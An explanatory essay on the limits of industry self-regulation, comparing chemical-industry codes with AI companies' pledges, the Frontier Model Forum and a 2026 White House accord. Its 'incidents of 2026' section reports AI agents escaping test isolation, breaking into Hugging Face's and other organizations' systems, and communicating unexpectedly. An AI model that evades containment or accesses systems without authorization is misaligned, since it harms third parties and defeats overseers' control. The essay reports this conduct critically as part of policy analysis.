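# Can industry consortia enforce safety standards on their members?

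## What it takes for an industry body to enforce a standard

An industry consortium is a body that competing companies form and fund to pursue a shared aim, which in hazardous industries is often safety. The companies write a common standard, promise to follow it, and assure the public that they will police themselves. Chemical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators have done this for decades, and companies that train advanced AI models have begun to. Enforcing the standard is harder than writing it. The consortium has to detect violations by members that fund it and may sit on its board, and then leave each violator worse off than if it had complied.

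"Self-regulation" is a loose term. Ogus (1997), in the law and economics encyclopedia entry *Self-Regulation*, uses it for everything from private arrangements that make no use of legal rules to rules that a state delegates to private bodies and then enforces. Where a body sits on that range determines what it can do to a company that misbehaves.

### Four kinds of body

Most American safety and environmental codes come from trade associations. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, a chapter for the National Academies, describes these as nonprofit organizations of competitors in a single industry. Membership is voluntary, dues pay for most of the work, and executives from member companies make up the board. Their usual work is lobbying, training, market information and group discounts. Of the thousands of national associations in the United States, Nash counted about seven that had written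 codes of environmental practice. An association can do little more to a lagging member than coax it, embarrass it in front of its peers, or expel it, and because it depends on dues, it has an obvious reason not to expel members.

A standards developer has even less power over a company. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote ISO 14001, a standard for how an organization manages its effects on the environment, but ISO has no penalty for a company that ignores it. Any pressure to follow the standard comes from others, such as customers. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to get certified to ISO 14001, so a supplier that ignored the standard risked losing its biggest customers.

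Certification is a formal statement that an organization or product met a standard when a certifier examined it. Certifiers are separate companies, and they can refuse or withdraw a certificate. This hurts an organization only as much as its customers, insurers or regulators care about the certificate.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for an industry, inspects its members and disciplines them, usually under a government agency's supervision. The American model comes from finance. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* recounts that SROs began as member-owned stock exchanges, and that a 1934 law made them partners of the federal regulators, with a duty to police their members. The best-known SRO today is FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms. It differs from a trade association partly because it is subject to a legal test.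 Under the U.S. Code's *Registered securities associations*, the Securities and Exchange Commission may register an association of brokers and dealers only if it finds that the association can enforce compliance by its members, whereas a trade association can announce a code without any such check. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* also requires the Commission to publish notice of each application and let interested people comment.

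### From rule to penalty

To enforce a standard, an industry body must set a rule precise enough to tell whether a company has broken it, monitor what companies do, decide whether a breach has occurred, and impose a sanction, which can range from a private warning to expulsion.

Many industry codes can't be enforced because their rules are too vague or undemanding for an auditor to catch a company breaking them. The American textile manufacturers' code asked members to describe how they had worked with suppliers and customers on environmental concerns, which a company could probably do in a letter. Nash found that trade association codes generally set no performance standards, except that some require members to obey existing law. The chemical industry's Responsible Care code called for ongoing reductions in waste without saying how large, and King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation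 Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, got further than most industry bodies in enforcing its code. The code told members to stop doing business with customers whose practices were inconsistent with it, a rule that a company could at least be seen to break. Monitoring was weak at first, with self-assessments due in July 1992. In 1994 the association started requiring members to mail their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and in 1998 it voted for on-site audits by third parties who belonged to neither the audited company nor its customers. A company whose management systems fell short had a year to fix them and had to pay for a second audit. By April 2000 the auditors had completed more than 120 audits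 and found three companies that needed a second one.

The board also suspended several companies for missing the 1992 deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies for refusing to take part in the policy review. It ended the memberships of nine others for refusing the on-site audit.

This is an impressive record for a trade association, but all of the companies had failed either to submit required material or to admit an inspector. Those are the easiest breaches to prove, and Nash records no expulsion for handling chemicals dangerously. The standard audit would not have found much evidence of that, because it checked that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks but did not check how the crew unloaded them. Some chemical manufacturers thought this was not enough, and a group of 18 paid for a separate inspection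 that did look at the unloading.

Enforcement therefore needs every step, and a strong sanction can't make up for weak monitoring. A body that threatens expulsion but never inspects its members will have no grounds to expel anyone. If it inspects, but the report belongs to the inspected company and nobody else has to read it, the company can ignore the finding. And if the board reads the report and agrees that the member broke the rule, but has no power to act, the audit serves only as advice to the member.

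The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a short summary of research on self-regulation programs, lists direct sanctions first among the features that effective programs share, followed by impartial checking. It also includes a forum where members can negotiate new rules, which matters because precise rules go out of date faster than vague ones.

### Why companies join, and why they cheat

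Competitors set up such a body despite these difficulties partly because outsiders can't tell them apart. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, call the result a "reputation commons", a good name that all the firms in an industry share and any one of them can spoil. They cite earlier research which found that when a drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company doing the recall.

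Barnett and King's study followed 735 firms with chemical operations through 92 industrial accidents between 1980 and 2000, and measured how the share prices of the firms *not* at fault moved over the five days after each accident. Before December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3 percent of their share price. After Bhopal, the loss was about 1.1 percent. Once the industry had launched its code at the end of 1989, the loss was negligible. Barnett and King also tested whether fading memories of Bhopal could explain the change, and found no significant effect of time alone.

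The other reason is fear of the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, adapt an economic model of a company trying to keep a rival out of its market. In their version, the rival is the public, which "enters" by campaigning for a law. Because a campaign takes sustained organizing and lobbying, the industry can deter it by giving the public part of what it wants in advance. Suppose, for illustration, that a pollution law would be worth $50 million to the public and the campaign for it would cost $20 million. If the companies clean up on their own until the law would add only $15 million, the campaign is no longer worth running. Maxwell and colleagues found support for this in data on toxic releases. A greater threat of regulation, which they gauged by the membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

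The theory explains real improvement, but it predicts a limit to it. In the example, the public still goes without $15 million of benefit because the companies have no reason to go further once the campaign is no longer worthwhile. If conservation groups lose members, or a government friendlier to the companies comes in, the companies can do less.

Both motives have the same weakness. A company benefits from the industry's good name and the absence of a law whether or not it did its part. Lenox (2003) distinguishes three resulting problems in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*.

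Free riding means benefiting from a group's reputation without helping to earn it. In the American chemical industry, the companies that stayed out of the code tended to be small or to make chemicals only as a sideline. The program survived despite these free riders because giants such as Dow and DuPont had so large a share in the industry's reputation that they still benefited from continuing.

Adverse selection is the tendency of a lax program to attract firms with bad records, which gain the most from a membership badge that nobody checks. Lenox reports a comparison of four trade association programs, covering more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programs, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programs that did not attract polluters had a history of expelling members. Lenox speculates that this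 history explains the difference, but four programs are too few to establish this.

After a company joins, moral hazard sets in, which is the temptation to take less care when somebody else bears part of the risk, as a driver with full insurance might. King and Lenox describe how a company sued after an accident can point to its membership in an industry code as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent, which gives it less reason to spend money on preventing accidents.

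An industry body can expel members that joined to deflect criticism or that relaxed their safety practices after joining, but expulsion does nothing about a company that never joined.

### The deterrence condition

How much enforcement is enough? Let *c* be what a company saves by breaking the rule, *p* the chance that the body catches and punishes it, and *S* the size of the penalty. For a company that cares only about money, compliance pays if

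*p* × *S* ≥ *c*

This is the deterrence condition, and it makes the point about the four steps exact because *p* is a product of probabilities. Suppose an audit has a 50 percent chance of covering the part of the plant where the breach is, the auditor then has a 50 percent chance of recognizing it as a breach, and the board then has an 80 percent chance of acting. This gives *p* = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2. If any of these probabilities is zero, *p* is zero, and no penalty, however large, will deter a breach.

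Using only its own powers, a voluntary body also can't raise *S* above *V*, the value of membership to the company. Lenox gives examples of groups that punished cheats quite harshly. In some New England fishing communities, lobstermen cut the buoys off the traps of anyone who overfished, and the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracized members who broke their commercial code. A modern trade association can't destroy a competitor's property, and antitrust law restricts boycotts, so the association can only impose penalties that the member agrees to accept. A company loses *V* if the body expels it, and it would resign and lose *V* rather than pay a larger fine.

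Suppose a breach saves a company $10 million but carries a probability *p* = 0.2 of losing a membership worth $30 million. The expected loss from cheating is 0.2 × $30 million = $6 million, so cheating pays. If better auditing raises *p* to 0.4, the expected loss becomes $12 million and the company should comply. If *p* stays at 0.2 but membership becomes worth $50 million, the expected loss is $10 million and the company just breaks even by cheating.

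However, auditing cannot deter a company that would gain more from a breach than it would lose by being expelled. If the breach saved $40 million and membership were worth $30 million, the company would cheat even if it were certain to be caught. A voluntary body is most likely to face this problem where safety is most expensive.

Enforcement therefore depends heavily on *V*, and there is reason to think that *V* is often small. Barnett and King found that after an accident elsewhere in the industry, members of the chemical code were no better protected from the damage than non-members. The code did improve the industry's reputation, but a company could keep its share of that benefit after resigning. Outsiders also get much of what lobbying achieves. A company that leaves does lose whatever the body can withhold, including training, discounts and, most importantly, access to customers who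 insist on membership. The chemical distributors could be strict partly because the manufacturers who supplied them were demanding proof of good practice. Where the law requires companies to be members in order to operate, *V* is the value of the whole business.

The formula omits some factors that help the enforcer. If outsiders hear of a penalty, an insurer may raise the member's premium or a buyer may go elsewhere, and the loss then exceeds *V*. But the chemical distributors' association refused to name the companies it had expelled. Professional norms also help, because some engineers will not sign off on a dangerous plant whatever the expected value of doing so. King and Lenox set out the argument that a code can spread such norms, shame laggards in front of other chief executives, and pass on practices that save money as well as reduce pollution. When complying saves money, *c* is negative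 and members need no deterrent.

An auditor's errors weaken deterrence. The probability *p* already accounts for missed breaches, but an auditor may also condemn a company that has done nothing wrong. If that happens with probability *q*, complying lowers a company's chance of punishment only by *p* − *q*, so the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*) × *S* ≥ *c*. In the example with *p* at 0.4 and membership worth $30 million, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 reduces the deterrent from $12 million to $9 million, and cheating pays again.

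People who study these bodies disagree about which of these quantities matters most and who can change it. One view is that codes without penalties fail, because the companies with most to hide will join and carry on as before. A second is that firms with a shared reputation discipline one another, because an accident at one harms them all. A third is that self-regulation works when government stands ready to take over, or to make private penalties effective, if the industry's own efforts fail. The fourth is that public authorities should do the enforcing, because companies will not reliably punish themselves through a body that they fund and can leave.

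## The voluntary bodies and pledges of AI companies, and what happens when one is broken

Companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, known as frontier developers, have one trade association devoted to safety, the Frontier Model Forum. Many have also signed pledges. The main pledges date from 2023 (to the White House), 2024 (at a summit in Seoul) and September 2026 (to the White House again). None of these arrangements has a published penalty for a company that breaks its commitments. Most also have no inspector, and some have no rule clear enough to determine whether a company has broken it.

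### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its *Our mission* page describes it as a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for trade associations, although unlike most of them it does not lobby. It works to identify good safety practices, support research, and help companies and governments exchange information about risks. It concentrates on the largest dangers, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

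Members' fees pay for the Frontier Model Forum, and members' employees sit on its board. Its *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists six directors, one from each member company, and four of them hold posts in policy or public affairs. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, when it averaged $500,000 per member. Even if the Forum spent all its revenue on inspections, it could not examine six companies of this size very closely.

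To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must meet the conditions listed on the Forum's *Membership* page. It must have the expertise and resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing the risks of those models, and support outside research and evaluations. It must also show that it reviews the safety of its models and that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". Members must take part in the Forum's activities and help fund its safety work for at least three years.

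These conditions would keep out a company that publishes nothing about safety. But they apply only to admission, and they include no later re-examination, third-party audit or procedure for expelling a member that stops meeting them. The Forum's bylaws might allow expulsion, but its published accounts of its governance do not mention it. The condition about safety reviews is also easy to satisfy, because a company could meet it without ever having delayed a model.

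The Frontier Model Forum has put more work into sharing information. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. Only members take part in the sharing, which covers three kinds of information: flaws in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats from people who try to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

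At first, outsiders could not tell whether anyone was using the agreement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, called the details of the agreement's implementation unclear in its *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The update did not give the volume of these exchanges or identify which companies contributed and which only received.

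The agreement also restricts how a member may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models and repairing the recipient's own security flaws. Disciplining another member is not on the list. If a company discloses a weakness that its rivals consider inexcusable, they can check their own systems for it, but the agreement gives them no way to use the disclosure against that company.

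### Pledges to governments

The White House commitments of 2023 were the first major promises that leading AI companies made to a government. Seven companies signed in July 2023 and eight more in September. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced that Apple had signed in July 2024. The eight promises included testing models for dangerous capabilities, sharing information about risks, and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The companies also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

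Some of these promises are specific enough for anyone to check, such as the promise to reward outsiders who report flaws. Others are closer to the textile manufacturers' code, which a company could satisfy by writing a letter. The signatories promised to advance privacy and to empower their trust and safety teams, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would prove a company had failed to do either.

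The government set up no way to monitor the promises, and then the administration that had obtained them left office. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written after the 2024 election, reports that the outlet asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration did not cancel the promises, but nobody in government was clearly responsible for holding companies to them.

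The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024 promised to develop safety frameworks, which are policies for evaluating and managing severe risks from their models. A framework can be much more precise than a promise to advance privacy. In it, a company can name a dangerous capability, set the level at which it will treat that capability as a problem, and specify what it will do then. But each company writes its own framework, so some may be stricter than others, and each company also interprets its own rules.

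The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. Two of the Forum's members, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign it. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company is to put in place:

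1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are also supposed to stop models from hacking into or otherwise accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
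4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

This is closer to an enforcement system than the earlier pledges were, because it includes an outside inspector and somebody who must read the inspector's report. Its weakness is that the company controls every layer. The Accord is not legally binding, and the National Law Review notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. It also lacks rules on who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent, or how the auditor should test a model, and companies do not have to publish the results. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the signatories have no common auditor, so six companies could hire six auditors who use six different methods.

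Trump called the Accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended it in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). He called it a significant positive step that every major American lab had committed to several layers of audits and reviews. He has a point, since each company had previously mostly decided for itself whether to have outside audits. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and wrote that it might make sense over time to turn the four steps into law.

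On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set some dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

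The deadlines improve the Accord because people can now see when a company misses one. If a company has no auditor on January 1, the White House can say so. However, the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so an auditor who starts work in December may not yet have any standards to audit against. The deadlines also leave open what would happen to a company that hired an auditor on time and then failed the audit. Nobody can expel a company from the Accord, whereas the chemical distributors' association could expel one for refusing an inspection.

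The table compares the four arrangements on the steps that enforcement requires.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rule | Who monitors | Who decides on a breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | The Forum, through its admission criteria | The Forum, at admission | No published procedure | None published |
| White House commitments, 2023 | The White House and the companies | Nobody | Nobody | None |
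| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Each company, in its own framework | No common inspector | Each company | None |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Each company, with joint standards to follow | An internal team and an auditor that the company hires | The company's own board committee | None |

### How well companies have kept their promises

No official body monitors the pledges, so researchers have tried to check whether companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the commitments word for word. One indicator was whether a company had a program for detecting insider threats. Two researchers independently scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363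 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average company satisfied 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple came last with 13 percent. Of the eight commitments, protecting model weights had the lowest scores, and 11 of the 16 companies got zero for it. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results section.

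A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing anything about it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to disclose exactly how they guard their model weights. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Companies that make no audio or images got full marks for labeling AI-generated ones, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company did something else that worked against them. The researchers also could not establish what the companies would have done if they had never signed.

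The six members of the Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. This lead is not clear evidence that the Forum improves its members' behavior, because the Forum requires members to publish safety guidelines and the study gave points for publishing things. Members should therefore have done well even if the Forum had no effect on them. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign the commitments. The other early signer, Inflection, scored 37 percent, which suggests that signing early did not by itself make a company diligent.

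The result suggests that the Forum has avoided adverse selection, since its members have better public records than the companies outside it. Its entry conditions may be part of the reason, but they cannot help with the companies that stay out. One of these is xAI, which was not among the six companies sharing information through the Forum in May 2026, although it signed the Accord that September.

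The Future of Life Institute grades companies on the quality of their safety practices, which is harder to judge than whether a document exists. For the summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, with a score of 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Meta had satisfied two thirds of the White House indicators, so a company can evidently produce much of the paperwork and still get a low grade from experts.

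The index is also the best available check on the idea behind the Seoul commitments. Five of the nine companies had published a safety framework by June 2026, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had not. The reviewers found that the published frameworks rarely contained measurable thresholds, without which outsiders cannot tell whether a company has exceeded its own limits. OpenAI's framework allows the company's leadership to override its internal safety advisers. xAI's framework does not name anyone with the authority to act when a model crosses a threshold.

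These grades have limits too. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. The reviewers could weigh the indicators as they saw fit. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), a policy that a careful company could disagree with.

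Neither exercise can replace an inspection. A company can raise its score by publishing more without changing anything else, and a company that keeps a breach hidden loses no points for it. In the deterrence condition, outside scoring raises *p*, the chance that someone catches a breach, mainly for promises about publication. It raises *p* much less for promises about what happens inside the company, including the security of model weights.

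### Changing the rule instead of breaking it

A company that writes its own standard can also avoid a breach by rewriting the standard before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic did this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to the capabilities of its models, had included a pledge to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

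The condition about competitors points to the argument for the change. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, it falls behind and less careful companies build the dangerous models anyway. On this view, a promise to stop alone would hurt the company that kept it and protect hardly anyone. It is also more honest to withdraw such a promise openly than to keep it on paper and ignore it when the time comes.

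Every company can make the same argument. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. If each company's duty to stop depends on what the others do, all of them can continue without breaking their own policies. One of the index's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

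The change does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's rating much, at least in this index. Anthropic still got the highest grade of the nine companies for its safety framework, a B-, because the reviewers considered the rest of it more detailed than any other company's. That is a defensible way to grade a document, but it means a company can withdraw its most demanding promise and still rank first.

An industry body could in principle solve this problem, because a careful company worries about being the only one to stop. If the members adopted a joint rule that they could change only together, no single company could delete it, and each would know that the rule bound its competitors too. None of the existing arrangements contains such a rule about pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said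 he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that this support depends on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had switched off certain safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models ran as agents, meaning they could use software tools as well as produce text. They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In a technical report on the incident, OpenAI described these actions as an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to solve the test.

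There had been warning signs. According to the report, agents found unexpected ways to communicate with one another in May, and in early July they compromised an internal system and caused an outage.

Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then entered other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta has disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment. All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

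The Frontier Model Forum had anticipated the danger. Its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), submitted to the American government in March, listed "rogue action" first among four security concerns about AI agents. On June 3, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face, the Forum issued a brief on security practices for agents. But the Forum's membership criteria do not require companies to follow its briefs, so a company that ignored this one would not have broken any membership rule.

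The Frontier Model Forum has taken no public action against the members concerned. As of September 10, 2026, its *Publications* page listed no statement about the incidents and no action against any member. Its next brief on agents, from July 31, is about their use of biological tools. The Forum may well have done something useful in private. Its information-sharing agreement covers capabilities related to cyberattacks and autonomous models, so OpenAI could have used it to warn the other members. A warning would help them avoid the same mistake, but it would not penalize the company that made it.

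Hugging Face, the injured party, tried to put pressure on OpenAI from outside the Forum. *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Clem Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI to release its complete records of the incident so that independent researchers could investigate. He also challenged OpenAI to put $100 million of computing resources into helping the Hugging Face community defend itself. OpenAI replied that it was conducting a review with external advisers, overseen by its own Safety and Security Committee, and would publish a report.

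OpenAI did publish a report, which is fairly candid about what went wrong, including the earlier warning signs. It also announced plans to strengthen the security of its research systems, monitor its models more closely and centralize its response to incidents. These measures are substantial, but OpenAI chose them itself, and Delangue had no body to complain to if he thought them inadequate.

Some companies also paused work. Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. The same month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after further incidents, and the Associated Press reported that the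 company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

The pauses are the best evidence that these companies will sometimes voluntarily accept a real disadvantage. A frontier developer that stops training loses time to its rivals, and in February Anthropic had declined to promise to give up that time. But unlike with a sanction, the company itself decides when a pause starts, how much work it covers and when the problem is fixed. A more reckless company could have had the same incident and carried on, and no industry body would have been in a position to object.

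Government had no ready answer either. In *Autonomous hacks show gap in US frontier AI risk response*, Whitford (2026) wrote that American lawmakers have difficulty with serious incidents that occur during testing and training but do not pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The incidents did lead to a new rule fairly quickly. The Accord followed in September, and its first layer requires that models not hack into systems in unintended ways.

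Under that rule, the company's internal controls or its auditor might catch the same break-in, and the report would go to a committee of the company's own board. The committee should then make sure that the company fixes the problem. If the committee did not, the Accord would not require anyone to tell the other signatories, the White House or the public.

### The case for a body that does not punish

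Defenders of the Frontier Model Forum can reply to this criticism that it never took on the job of policing its members. It exists partly so that engineers at rival companies can warn one another about dangerous flaws, and they will do so only if they trust that the warning will not be used against them. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum argues that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or a loss of competitive advantage.

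The argument has some force, given the deterrence condition. A larger penalty makes compliance more attractive when an outside inspector finds breaches, but it also makes silence more attractive when the body learns about breaches mostly from the companies that commit them. Suppose a company would report nine out of ten near misses if it faced no consequences, but only one out of ten if it faced a fine. If the Forum introduced the fine, it would hear about far fewer near misses, and other members would repeat mistakes they could have avoided.

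Expulsion would be an especially awkward sanction for the Forum. The main thing it can withhold is information about threats and vulnerabilities, and a company that has just lost control of its models is the one that most needs it. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with frontier developers outside its membership. This would probably make the industry safer, but a company would then lose even less by being expelled.

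The Frontier Model Forum's brief leaves room for others to hold companies to account. It separates voluntary information sharing, which would cover minor incidents and near misses, from incident reporting, which would cover serious ones. In incident reporting, a company formally notifies a government authority, usually because a law or an agreement obliges it to. The brief cites aviation and nuclear energy as industries that have faced similar problems.

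This division of labor is reasonable, but it works only if a company that causes serious harm must answer to somebody with the power to act. That accountability makes a confidential channel for near misses easier to defend. Neither the Accord nor the earlier pledges establish anyone with that power.

The confidentiality defense also covers only part of the Forum's work. Confidentiality matters when a company discloses a new way around its safeguards, but much less for the good practices the Forum publishes. The Forum could ask each member once a year whether it follows the published practices on securing agents, have an outsider check the answers, and name the members that don't follow them, all without revealing any shared vulnerability. The members on its board would have to agree to this, and some of them would be voting on whether to publish their own failures.

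## The view that codes without penalties fail: the chemical industry

Most safety codes are hard to evaluate because outsiders don't know how member companies behaved before the code or would have behaved without it. The American chemical industry is an exception because its plants have had to report their toxic releases to the federal government since 1987. In October 1989, its main trade association adopted Responsible Care, a detailed code with almost no penalties for violating it. Researchers could therefore compare companies in the program with similar companies outside it. They found no sign that the code had reduced pollution, and this is the best evidence for the view that codes without penalties fail.

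### What members had to do

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which became the American Chemistry Council in 2000, had about 180 members, which together made most of the industry's output. King and Lenox report that the share of the public with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. People did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except near the plants.

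A company had to adopt Responsible Care to stay in the association. The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, which covered emergency planning with local communities, pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, and "product stewardship", meaning some responsibility for how suppliers and customers handle chemicals. The program required over 100 practices. Most obliged a company to have certain procedures or specialists, and the company chose its own targets.

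Each year, a member company also assessed its own progress, its chief executive signed the result, and the company sent it to the association. According to Nash, at first only a consultant saw the individual reports and combined them into a figure for the whole membership. Members had no deadline until 1996, when the board gave them until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place.

From 1994 a member could ask for an outside review, in which a team of industry managers and at least one person from the local community interviewed its staff. The team checked, for instance, that the company had a written plan for responding to a spill during transport, but did not judge whether the plan would work. The company owned the report and decided who could read it. By July 2000, about half the members had gone through a review. When the association tried to persuade Ford that Responsible Care was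 as good as ISO 14001, Ford insisted on an independent third-party audit.

The association's stated policy was to revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the code, but by its own account it never expelled anyone. From 1996 it gave the names of lagging companies to a committee of its board, and board members and staff contacted those companies and urged them to do more. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". In June 2000 the board decided to rank members from 1 to 191 on parts of the code and to circulate the ranking among them.

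### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox took their data from the Toxics Release Inventory, the Environmental Protection Agency's public record of what American plants release, for the years 1987 to 1996. Their sample had 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms, of which 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

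Adding up pounds of pollution would have been misleading, because the inventory includes both food coloring and phosgene, a chemical weapon. King and Lenox instead weighted each of 246 chemicals by the inverse of its "reportable quantity", the size of accidental spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. This is one pound for a very toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol. A plant's emissions for the year are then

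*E* = Σ (*e* ÷ *r*)

where *e* is the number of pounds it released of each chemical and *r* is that chemical's reportable quantity. A plant that released 10,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol and 3 pounds of arsenic would score 10,000 ÷ 5,000 + 3 ÷ 1 = 5, with most of the score coming from the arsenic.

They also had to adjust for plant size and line of business, since big plants emit more than small ones and makers of synthetic fibers emit more than makers of industrial gases. For each year and each narrow line of business, they estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They scored each plant by how many standard deviations its emissions were above or below that level. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size. Its improvement was the fall in that score from one year to the next, so a firm that cut its emissions only as fast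 as its peers would show no improvement.

Firms that polluted heavily for their size and line of business were more likely to be members in 1990, and so were firms in dirtier lines of business. This is adverse selection, although King and Lenox found no sign that it was getting worse, since clean firms were not leaving and polluters were not joining in large numbers. Larger firms, firms that specialized in chemicals and firms with well-known names were also more likely to belong.

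After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. Between 1990 and 1996 the gap was 0.045 standard deviations a year among firms and 0.021 among plants. Both gaps were unlikely to be due to chance, but they were small compared with how much a typical firm's score changed from year to year.

King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself at other times. This removes lasting differences between firms, such as a habit of reporting emissions more carefully, but it means that only firms that joined or left during the period can show an effect of membership. Firms still did worse as members, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. King and Lenox therefore advise caution about the claim that the code slowed its members' improvement, though they are more confident that it did not speed it up.

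Comparing emissions before and after the code began gives the critics better evidence. After 1989, the annual rate at which non-members cut their toxicity-weighted emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. This difference remained significant when King and Lenox compared each firm, or each plant, only with itself.

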